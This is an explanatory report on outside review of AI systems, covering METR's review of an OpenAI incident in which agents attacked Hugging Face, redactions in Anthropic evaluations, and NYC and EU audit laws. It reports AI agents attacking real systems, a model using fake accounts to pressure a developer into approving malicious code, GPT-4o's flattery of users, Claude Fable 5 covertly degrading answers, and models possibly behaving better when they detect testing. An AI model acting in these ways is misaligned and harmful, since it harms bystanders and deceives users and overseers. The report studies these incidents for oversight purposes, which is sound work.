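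OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the outside assessment informed the company's analysis, so comparing the two reports may understate what the outsiders contributed.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was disappointed by OpenAI's report and far more impressed by the one from METR and Redwood. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), he complained that OpenAI had reflected too little on its decisions and safety culture. The outside reviewers couldn't fill that gap because their agreement with OpenAI excluded its safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies. They also had no chance to check OpenAI's report before publication.

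Critics thought the team was much too small and its questions too narrow. The investigation did not cover the agents' use of unapproved message boards in training, which began in May, or their compromise of OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The investigators could not query the internal model responsible for most of the activity. They relied heavily on another OpenAI model to read the transcripts, and that model had played a small part in the attack. Some critics refused to call the work independent because OpenAI could redact the report and decline to invite the investigators again.

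The investigators needed AI to read the 70,000 messages and files. Spending ten seconds on each would have taken 194 hours, and three people working eight hours a day for six days have only 144.

The investigators acknowledged these limits, calling their investigation brief and listing what it excluded. But they argued that it is very valuable to bring in outsiders while the developer is still trying to understand an incident. OpenAI had given them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and had twice invited them back when the original two days proved too short. They called the arrangement an "excellent precedent".

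The report is valuable as a study of the agents' behaviour, and the public would know much less without it. But the critics are right that it can't serve as an independent check on OpenAI. It doesn't show whether the company's new monitoring would catch a similar attack.

### From vetoes to redactions

A developer can influence an outside review without changing its conclusions, by choosing which evidence the public sees. When METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report in March, Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication. Anthropic did not use either power to suppress a conclusion, though METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about the model's training. METR said at the time that it hoped to let companies redact future reviews but not veto them.

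On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. It was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and had begun discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic said that evaluators need expertise in how tests of advanced models can go wrong, and that they shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

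Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that six METR staff could publish their conclusions without a veto. However, EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that Anthropic kept the right to demand some redactions. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that access alone isn't enough and that expertise and repeatable tests also matter.

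Five days after the announcement, METR published a review it had agreed to under the old terms, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal report and described their work as relatively lightweight. They tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models' misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not redact any of it.

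On November 5, METR published the results of its deeper access in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, and also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), assesses how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

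| Review | What the reviewers saw | Developer's power over the text | What the developer removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Full risk report, an internal review and answers to questions | Veto and redaction | Details in one minor issue |
| Wijk and colleagues on Hugging Face, August 2026 | More than 1,000 transcripts, and conversations with staff | Redaction of non-public information | Nothing important beyond what the report notes |
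| Jurkovic and colleagues on misalignment, October 2026 | Internal risk report only | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| METR on research speed, November 2026 | Private risk report and extensive internal data | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The review with deep access had the most evidence redacted, and the one based on a single document had none. Reviewers who see more confidential information have more to leave out, so ranking these reviews by their number of redactions would be a mistake.

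Reviewers might also soften a report in advance to avoid a veto, and that would leave no trace. A redaction does less damage if reviewers are allowed to say that it happened and whether their conclusions depended on the redacted material. METR had permission to do this in November. Its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, likewise stated that no company had removed important information without a note in the text.

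Even so, readers of the November assessment could not check how METR had weighed the missing evidence. This is a serious limitation because METR said much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team with the same material might have reached a different conclusion.

The assessment also showed how a true public statement can omit something important. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. The private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". At 1.97, a year's research takes 185 days, less than three days longer than at exactly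 two.

### What frontier auditors would need

By late 2026, AI companies had begun to promise more outside testing and review. Anthropic, for instance, signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to use independent auditors or evaluators. People also discussed whether outsiders could verify promises to slow AI development, or check that companies were following their own safety policies.

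A month after the Hugging Face report, one of its investigators, Cotra (2026), warned in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that discussion of auditing had moved beyond what the science could support. Cotra thinks auditing is a valuable aim, but auditors need clear claims to verify, and companies don't yet make standardised claims about whether people could lose control of AI. Researchers also have no settled method of measuring that risk. When a model does well on an alignment test, it may be hard to tell whether its training merely taught it to pass.

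Pollution auditors in Gujarat can compare emissions with legal limits, and financial auditors can check accounts against accounting rules. AI auditors have no comparable limits or rules for deciding whether a risk is low, so readers have to trust their judgement as well as their honesty. The audit standards and accreditation that Brundage and colleagues proposed would help readers judge an auditor's independence, but they would not provide a way to measure the risk, which has yet to be developed.

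Cotra wants companies to publish more of the evidence, because researchers can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgements. Anthropic replies, in effect, that it can't publish everything because some information would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive. It proposes to give evaluators deep access and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

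The disagreement is about how much a trusted intermediary, such as an auditor, can replace open evidence. On a narrow question, such as whether a company fixed a particular flaw, an auditor can probably replace most of it by repeating the attack and publishing the success rate without revealing the method. Evidence on whether a model would ever try to escape human control is much harder to summarise, because experts who have seen it may still disagree about what it means. The November redactions concerned a question of this harder kind.

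Companies could also commission two teams to examine the same confidential material separately and publish whether they agreed. This would cost more and expose the material to more people, but it would give readers some idea of how much a conclusion depended on who reached it.

### Tests that affected real systems

The attack on Hugging Face came from OpenAI's own tests. Tests that outsiders designed or ran have also affected real systems.

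All four incidents that Anthropic reported happened in cybersecurity evaluations built by one outside partner. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. As is standard in such evaluations, the models ran without the cyber safeguards used in Anthropic's released products. Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected.

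Three incidents in the first 141,000 transcripts is about one in 47,000. At that rate, a tester who ran 50,000 agents with the same faulty setup should expect about one incident. Developers now run these tests on that scale. OpenAI, for example, launched tens of thousands of agents in the experiments that led to the Hugging Face attack.

Another accident happened at AISI, whose tests had helped OpenAI and Anthropic improve their safeguards. In July 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's developer to approve it. AISI said no harm resulted, but the developer had not agreed to take part in an experiment. The Menlo Report asked researchers to consider such bystanders.

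In comparisons after the accident, both Anthropic and AISI found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. They disagreed about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models may have been better trained, or they may have realised they were being tested.

Testers face a trade-off in deciding how much to isolate a model. If they isolate it completely, it may notice that its surroundings are artificial and behave better than it normally would. Connecting it to real systems makes the test more convincing, but exposes people outside the test to whatever the model does.

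On October 1, AISI published an account of security changes to its evaluations and the work that remained. A few days earlier, it had reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without authorisation more often than previous OpenAI models did. AISI found this entirely in simulations, so testers can still catch some dangerous behaviour without putting bystanders at risk.

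## Public consultation and public complaint

Few people could do the work of METR or the government institutes, but anyone who uses a chatbot can say how it should behave. Some developers ask for these views before the design is settled, while others hear them only after a release, as Twitter did when users complained about how it cropped photos. A developer that invites feedback can recruit a balanced sample, but it also chooses the questions. People who complain can raise any issue they like, though they may have little in common with the users who stay silent.

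### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Anthropic trains its Claude chatbots partly with *Constitutional AI*. An AI model compares pairs of answers against a list of written principles, called the constitution, and training steers the chatbot towards the answers that fit better. The principles are in ordinary English, so people without technical knowledge can write them. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults to write such principles.

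The sample matched the US adult population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which the survey company's tools couldn't track. The researchers also screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a trial run without this filter had produced poor data. This excluded people who have never heard of generative AI but may still have to deal with a chatbot when it replaces a telephone helpline.

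Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements. Each participant had to vote on 30 statements before adding any, which cut down on repetition and nonsense. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then cut the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates, offensive statements and requests that training on principles couldn't meet, such as for the AI to report illegal activity.

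To choose among these, software sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns and gave each statement a score:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

A statement that 86% of each group supported would score 0.74. One with 90% support in the larger group and 50% in the smaller would score only 0.45, even though about 76% of all participants would have agreed with it. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off score at 0.723.

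*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The scoring was meant to prevent majority rule, and it protects any group that votes differently enough for the software to identify it, but not a minority spread across both groups. If 5% of each group had a disability and all of them opposed a rule that 90% of everyone else supported, the rule would score 0.73 and enter the constitution.

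The researchers merged similar statements and turned each into an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." About half of the resulting concepts also appeared in Anthropic's constitution. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities. It more often described behaviour to aim for than behaviour to avoid.

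Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. Both had the same training data, number of training steps and random seeds.

| | Public's principles | Anthropic's principles |
|---|---|---|
| Language and general knowledge, correct answers | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics, correct answers | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rating points | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
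| Harmlessness, rating points | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |
| Social bias | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

The ratings come from people who chatted with two models at once and chose the better answer. Huang and colleagues describe the models as equally harmless overall, but the 22-point gap in favour of the model based on Anthropic's principles narrowly reached statistical significance. On the usual scale for such ratings, a gap of that size means raters would prefer that model's answer about 53 times in 100.

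The bias test uses questions that the preceding text doesn't answer to measure whether the model falls back on a stereotype. For example, a passage might mention an old man and a young man, followed by a question about which one struggled with his phone. A model that has learned to be impartial should do well on such questions, so the public's emphasis on impartiality could plausibly explain the result. But a constitution written by Anthropic's staff with the same emphasis might have done just as well. The experiment shows that these principles reduced measured bias, but it doesn't show that public authorship contributed to the reduction.

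Huang and colleagues also had no direct test of whether the model obeyed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to investigate how far such a model follows any particular one. Some individual answers suggested an effect. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public's principles explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model declined to answer. On political opinion questions, the first model declined more often, so its answers matched every part of the US political spectrum slightly less well.

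The participants agreed on short phrases and never saw the finished model. Two people who both want an "unbiased" chatbot may still disagree about what it should say on abortion. The researchers suggest showing participants examples of a model's behaviour, which OpenAI did the following year.

### OpenAI's consultation on its Model Spec

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, a document that describes how it wants its models to behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries reviewed prompts on which reasonable people might differ. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to read English. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of between 5 and 20 prompts and explained each ranking.

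OpenAI then had one of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers by the Spec's rules. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time on average. If that figure counts pairs of answers, it is well above the 50% expected from random ranking. But it may be weaker evidence about the Spec than it seems, because OpenAI had already trained the model on human preference data, and the model might have agreed with participants even where the Spec was vague. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

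Researchers and a reasoning model turned these disagreements into proposed changes. The model could handle far more data but missed some things that a person noticed, such as how participants wanted a chatbot to treat indirect signs of suicidal intent. Staff then reviewed the proposals. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final wording matched what they had meant.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's announcement, gives the wording of one change OpenAI adopted. The Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content". The new text allowed content for "an unspecified or broad audience" on any topic, including a particular politician or party. Both versions prohibited exploiting a person's or group's characteristics to manipulate them. The change cleared up an ambiguity but left the policy much as it was.

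OpenAI turned down a more substantial request from many participants, who wanted the models to write political content for particular audiences. It refused because someone could use this to target individuals on a large scale. The refusal was probably right, and it points to a weakness in the method. A participant who sees one letter written for retired farmers may find it useful and harmless, because a single answer doesn't reveal the danger of someone sending a million such letters.

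A large share of participants also favoured letting consenting adults get erotica from the chatbot. OpenAI agreed in principle but postponed the change until it had better safeguards. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an "adult mode", which the company then delayed twice. It shelved the plan indefinitely in March 2026 after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

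The main practical problem was keeping children out. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that OpenAI's age check mistook about 12% of minors for adults, and that 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week. If all of them had gone through the check, about 12 million would have passed. OpenAI had listed as a limitation of the consultation that participants could judge erotica without considering children's safety. The adults who wanted the feature were not wrong about their own interests, but it would also have affected minors.

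Adopting a change to OpenAI's Model Spec also doesn't by itself change how the models behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the Spec usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of the company's current models, and that training can lag behind it. OpenAI says that public feedback has led to many changes since 2024, but its staff approve every one. To show that the 2025 consultation changed the answers users got, OpenAI would have to run the same prompts on models from before and after it, and have a new group of participants rank the answers. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five underlying values, as *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes.

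### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Unlike ChatGPT users, who can quit if they dislike it, people who need welfare can't avoid the system that checks their applications. Starting in 2021, Amsterdam tried to build such a system fairly. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, the city's program, Smart Check, used 15 pieces of information to pick out applications that might need further investigation, and a city employee then examined them.

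Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) describes the city's attempt to prove that it could use AI to detect welfare fraud ethically and effectively. Amsterdam consulted experts, tested for bias, added technical safeguards and asked for feedback from the people the program would affect. According to Pulitzer Center, this was more or less every recommendation in the ethical AI playbook. Amsterdam's research platform reports that citizen participation played a crucial role in the development phase, but that the team found it hard to present the project in a way people could understand.

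In its first tests, the program unfairly singled out migrants and men, according to The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a commentator's account. The city tried to correct this by reweighting the training data, which means counting some past cases more heavily than others. For instance, if investigators had looked into migrants too readily, cases involving migrants could count for less.

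A correction of this kind works only to the extent that new applications resemble the old ones. In the pilot, which used real applications, the program was instead biased against Dutch nationals and women. The city concluded that the program was neither fair nor effective enough. City council members held an extra technical session on the evaluation and then agreed to end the project.

Whether that counts as success depends on the purpose of the scrutiny. It did not produce a better system, so it failed by the definition of an outcome gain. But it can count as a success under beneficence, the duty to do good and prevent harm, because the decision spared future applicants a program that would have flagged some of them unfairly. The city had also announced before the pilot ended that the results would decide whether the new way of working was better for its citizens, and a meaningful test of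 that had to allow for rejecting the system.

Stopping an unfair program helps less if the old method is also unfair. After Smart Check ended, employees continued to choose which applications to investigate without it, and they have their own biases. Suppose the program wrongly flags 60 of every 1,000 honest applicants and employees wrongly flag 50. Stopping the program then spares 10 people in every 1,000. If employees wrongly flag 80, stopping it means 20 more people are wrongly flagged. A city that ends such a project should therefore keep measuring what replaces it.

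The consultation's contribution is also uncertain, because the city made the decision after a pilot that it evaluated itself. Experts and welfare recipients may have persuaded the city to test more carefully, but they didn't make the program fair before the pilot. This isn't surprising, since a welfare recipient can explain why an investigation is frightening or which question is intrusive, but can't tell from a description how often the program will make mistakes about women.

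Amsterdam's openness then exposed it to more criticism than less careful authorities faced. After a public records request, the city gave Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* several versions of the program and data on real applicants, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had never run code to check whether its model singled out vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias (Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*). Amsterdam's failure was known once its own pilot ended, while the failures in Rotterdam and France became known only after journalists had investigated.

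### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how the company failed to catch the problem before release.

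Before the release, the results of OpenAI's standard tests looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some of the in-house expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they didn't name sycophancy and some were more worried about its tone and style. The release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' measurable approval more weight than the testers' vague unease and went ahead with the release.

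Users' approval may have helped cause the model's flattery as well as hide it. OpenAI had added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The company believes that this reward and other changes together weakened the part of training that had kept flattery in check.

An average rating can also conceal rare but serious harm. Suppose 60% of users prefer a new version, but it encourages one user in 1,000 to do something dangerous. A test with 10,000 users would show a clear preference for the new version, while only about ten people would be in danger. Those people might have pressed the thumbs-up button because the chatbot told them what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week, and at that scale the same rate would endanger 500,000 people.

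OpenAI monitored user feedback and its own internal signals over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Users' complaints probably sped this up, though the company doesn't separate their effect from the effect of its own monitoring. The complaints seem to contradict the A/B test results because the two groups of users were judging different things. A thumbs-up records whether someone liked a reply, while a complaint may come from someone who has read a dozen replies, or seen a stranger's conversation, and thought about how they would affect a vulnerable person.

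Restoring the old version removed the new harm but left users no better off than before the update. Any lasting benefit has to come from the changes to the release process that OpenAI announced:

- Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a release, even if A/B tests look good and the evidence against the model is only qualitative.
- Sycophancy tests become part of the checks before release.
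- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- OpenAI announces even small updates and explains their known limitations.

The rule about blocking a release addresses the cause of the mistake, because it lets a tester's judgement outweigh a popularity score. It is also the hardest for outsiders to check. If OpenAI held back an update in 2026 because testers found its manner unpleasant, the public would probably never hear of it. The sycophancy tests would be easier to verify if the company published the withdrawn April update's scores beside those of each later model, since a test that failed to flag that update would clearly be no use.

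The case suggests that a developer should ask expert testers for their overall impression as well as their answers to set questions, and decide beforehand what it will do if the impression is bad. It doesn't show that outside experts would have done better, since the testers who had doubts were staff.

### Hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

The GPT-4o complaints came from ordinary users who had noticed a change. In June 2026, a much smaller, more expert group objected to something Anthropic had designed so that users wouldn't notice it.

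Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9 with a 319-page system card, a document that describes a model's safety tests and safeguards. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that one paragraph of the card disclosed a limit on help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. When the system detected such a request, it would weaken the model's answer without telling the user. For restricted cybersecurity and biology requests, by contrast, the system notified users and sent them to a less powerful model. Anthropic estimated that the hidden limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

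Within hours, researchers, developers and policy experts protested on social media. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, which would increase the imbalance of power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was a pretext for monopoly. The critics included safety experts who usually side with the company.

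Anthropic apologised and said that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It promised to make the limit visible, which its critics agreed it should do. It kept the limit itself, although the critics had most to gain from its removal, and warned that more harmless requests might be blocked while it refined the filters. The programmer Simon Willison welcomed the change but thought that Anthropic should drop this kind of refusal altogether (Willison (2026)).

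Making the limit visible was an improvement for users, who can now take a refused task elsewhere instead of relying on a deliberately degraded answer. A hidden limit could also have distorted outside measurements of Fable 5's abilities, because a researcher with black-box access couldn't have told whether a poor answer came from a lack of ability or from the limit. The drawback of visible refusals is that people trying to evade the limit can see when they need to rephrase a request.

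The critics knew the subject well, but many of them did the kind of work that the limit restricted. If slowing such work makes the world safer, as Anthropic evidently believed, the people who would benefit are spread across the whole population and had no reason to read the system card, so their silence is not evidence of what they would have wanted. The critics made good arguments about secrecy, and the quick reversal shows that they had influence, but the amount of protest doesn't show whether the remaining limit is justified.

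A representative consultation would probably have missed the problem. In a random sample of 1,000 requests, the chance of including even one that the limit affected is:

1 − 0.9997^1,000 ≈ 26%

Even then, the user wouldn't have known. The critics could object only because Anthropic had described the limit in its system card. Another developer might conclude that it is safer to leave such a paragraph out.

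## Audits required by law

A law can require a company to commission audits and publish the results, rather than leaving it to choose what to disclose. New York City began enforcing such a law for hiring software in 2023. The European Union's rules for the largest online platforms, which include yearly audits, took effect that same year.

### The impact ratio in New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote, for instance by ranking CVs. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced it since July 5, 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates about the tool.

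The audit covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, but not age or disability. For each group the auditor works out the selection rate, which is the share of applicants whom the tool selects, and then the impact ratio:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a tool selects 60 of 200 white applicants (30%) and 33 of 150 Black applicants (22%). The impact ratio for Black applicants is 22 / 30, or about 0.73. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule.

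Local Law 144 itself sets no minimum ratio. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the law does not require employers to act on a disparity their audit reveals. The employer in the example could post its ratio of 0.73 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor counts how many in each group score above the median. This can miss a disparity in who the employer selects. Suppose 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women score above the median, which gives women a ratio of 0.92. An employer that interviews only the 20 highest scorers might interview 14 men and 6 women, a ratio of 0.43.

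### Why a missing audit need not be a violation

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. A tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. So one employer may need an audit for a program that another can use without one. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use.

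In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits, as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking what the students found and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both.

An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or might have posted the audit somewhere hard to find. It might also be unaware of the law, still looking for an auditor, or keeping a finished audit private. Outsiders can't tell which explanation applies, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". The 18 audits amount to 5% of the 391 employers, but the compliance rate depends on how many of those employers the law covers. If it covered only 20, the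 rate would be 90%, and if it covered 300, the rate would be 6%.

Employers with bad results have a reason to hide them. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A discrimination case can cost far more, and a published ratio below 0.8 could help the plaintiff win. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. But in a companion study, people who work in the auditing industry said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market violated the four-fifths rule. Some said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

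Selective publication could explain much of that gap. Suppose 40 of 100 audited tools have a ratio below 0.8. If half of the employers with good results publish them, but only one in 20 with bad results does, the public sees 30 good audits and 2 bad ones. About 6% of the published tools then have a ratio below 0.8, compared with 40% of all audited tools.

### Missing applicants and invented ones

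*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger set of 116 audits published by early November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This percentage can't be compared directly with the nine ratios in 386, because an audit contains many ratios and is counted if even one of them is low.

In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much difference these people could make. For any group, the lowest possible selection rate is:

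lowest rate = known members selected / (known members who applied + applicants of unknown group)

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.90. Another 20 applicants did not give their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the rate for women would be 45 / 120, or 37.5%, and the ratio would fall to 0.75. Under this worst-case assumption, 70% of the ratios that the researchers could check would be below 0.8. Applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group, however, and when the researchers assumed that they had the same mix of backgrounds as the other applicants, 28% of the ratios were below 0.8.

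Some audits included no real applicants. The law permits invented test data when there are too few real cases, and 16% of the audit reports used it. In at least one, the auditor used a random number generator to score made-up applicants. Random scores average about the same for every group, whatever the real tool does, so such an audit can't detect bias. The law also allows auditors to pool data from several employers, so an employer's audit may include little or no data about its own hiring.

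### The Comptroller's review of enforcement

In a December 2025 audit covering July 2023 to June 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective" and criticised how the responsible department handled complaints and reviewed compliance (DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026)). His staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the department had found one (RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026)).

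The department had particular trouble enforcing the law against employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's summary, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Enforcement depended on complaints, and applicants who didn't know that software had rejected them wouldn't know to complain.

The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the city promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells these audits, so it would gain from stricter enforcement. Better enforcement should lead to more published audits, but it would not require anyone to fix a biased tool.

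### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit every year, at their own expense. For each legal duty, the auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments", or "negative". According to *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), an auditor whose opinion is anything other than "positive" must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform must then publish its response and justify rejecting any recommendation.

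KPMG (2026) counted the opinions in the first two rounds:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

KPMG calls this a steady improvement, but it audits some of these platforms itself, and the second round included services new to the process. The three shares also add up to 100%, so they evidently exclude duties on which an auditor gave no opinion. Suppose an auditor judges 100 duties and finds 11 violations. If it declines to judge five of those 11 the next year, it will report six violations among 95 duties, or about 6%, although the platform has changed nothing.

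Auditors withhold opinions most often where the European Commission is already investigating. In the first round, EY gave no opinion on 14 provisions for Facebook, on the grounds that the Commission might hold evidence EY had not seen. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, finds no legal basis for these gaps and observes that an audit should matter most where a regulator suspects a violation. The auditors' worry is understandable, since a clear opinion might later conflict with the Commission's findings and expose them to legal claims, but an audit is much less useful if it leaves out the provisions under suspicion.

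FTI Consulting, which audited X, was the only auditor in the first round to give negative opinions on the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content. For example, X said it had assessed the risks from its use of data but couldn't produce the assessment. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, recounts that X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the Commission's investigation, and then hired another firm, BDO. BDO gave no opinion on the duties under investigation.

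Replacing an auditor is not improper in itself, and some other EU rules require it, but only X and AliExpress did so among the 19 services audited in both rounds. Whatever X's motive, the law let it drop an auditor that had criticized it, much as factories in Gujarat could before the trial there.

A critical auditor who stays may not change much either. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that, in the 2026 round, FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year running. Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its whole site, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI rejected the argument, but only the Commission can impose a penalty.

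### How thoroughly the auditors tested

EY's contract with Meta stated that EY would give no opinions on how to interpret the law. According to Holznagel, EY used the wording of the DSA as its standard, along with Meta's own definitions where these existed. Auditing a company against its own definitions can make the audit easy to pass.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) compares the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. One rule forbids ads based on profiling when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor. Meta's auditors took this to mean the age the user had entered, so a 13-year-old who claimed to be 20 would count as an adult. YouTube's auditors wrote that they had validated its method of telling minors from adults "with reasonable accuracy", but gave no accuracy figure.

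TikTok's auditor, KPMG, was more candid on another rule, saying it lacked the evidence to determine whether users' settings had properly changed their recommendations throughout the period. Solarova and colleagues noticed that TikTok received worse conclusions where its auditor admitted such limits, while other platforms passed despite similar gaps. If this is typical, platforms benefit when their auditors are vague. But the comparison covers only four reports, and the confidential versions may describe better tests.

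Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors also run automated accounts that imitate users, such as a teenager who watches certain videos, and record what the platform shows them. Earlier research found that TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never posted a comment. An auditor who only read TikTok's documents could have believed those explanations.

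The audits gave the public some new information. Facebook, for instance, disclosed that it considers a decision on a user's complaint "timely" if it comes within 72 hours. But the auditors' recommendations on systemic risk were mostly about paperwork, such as clearer policies on when to carry out an extra risk assessment, and a platform can follow those without changing what users see.

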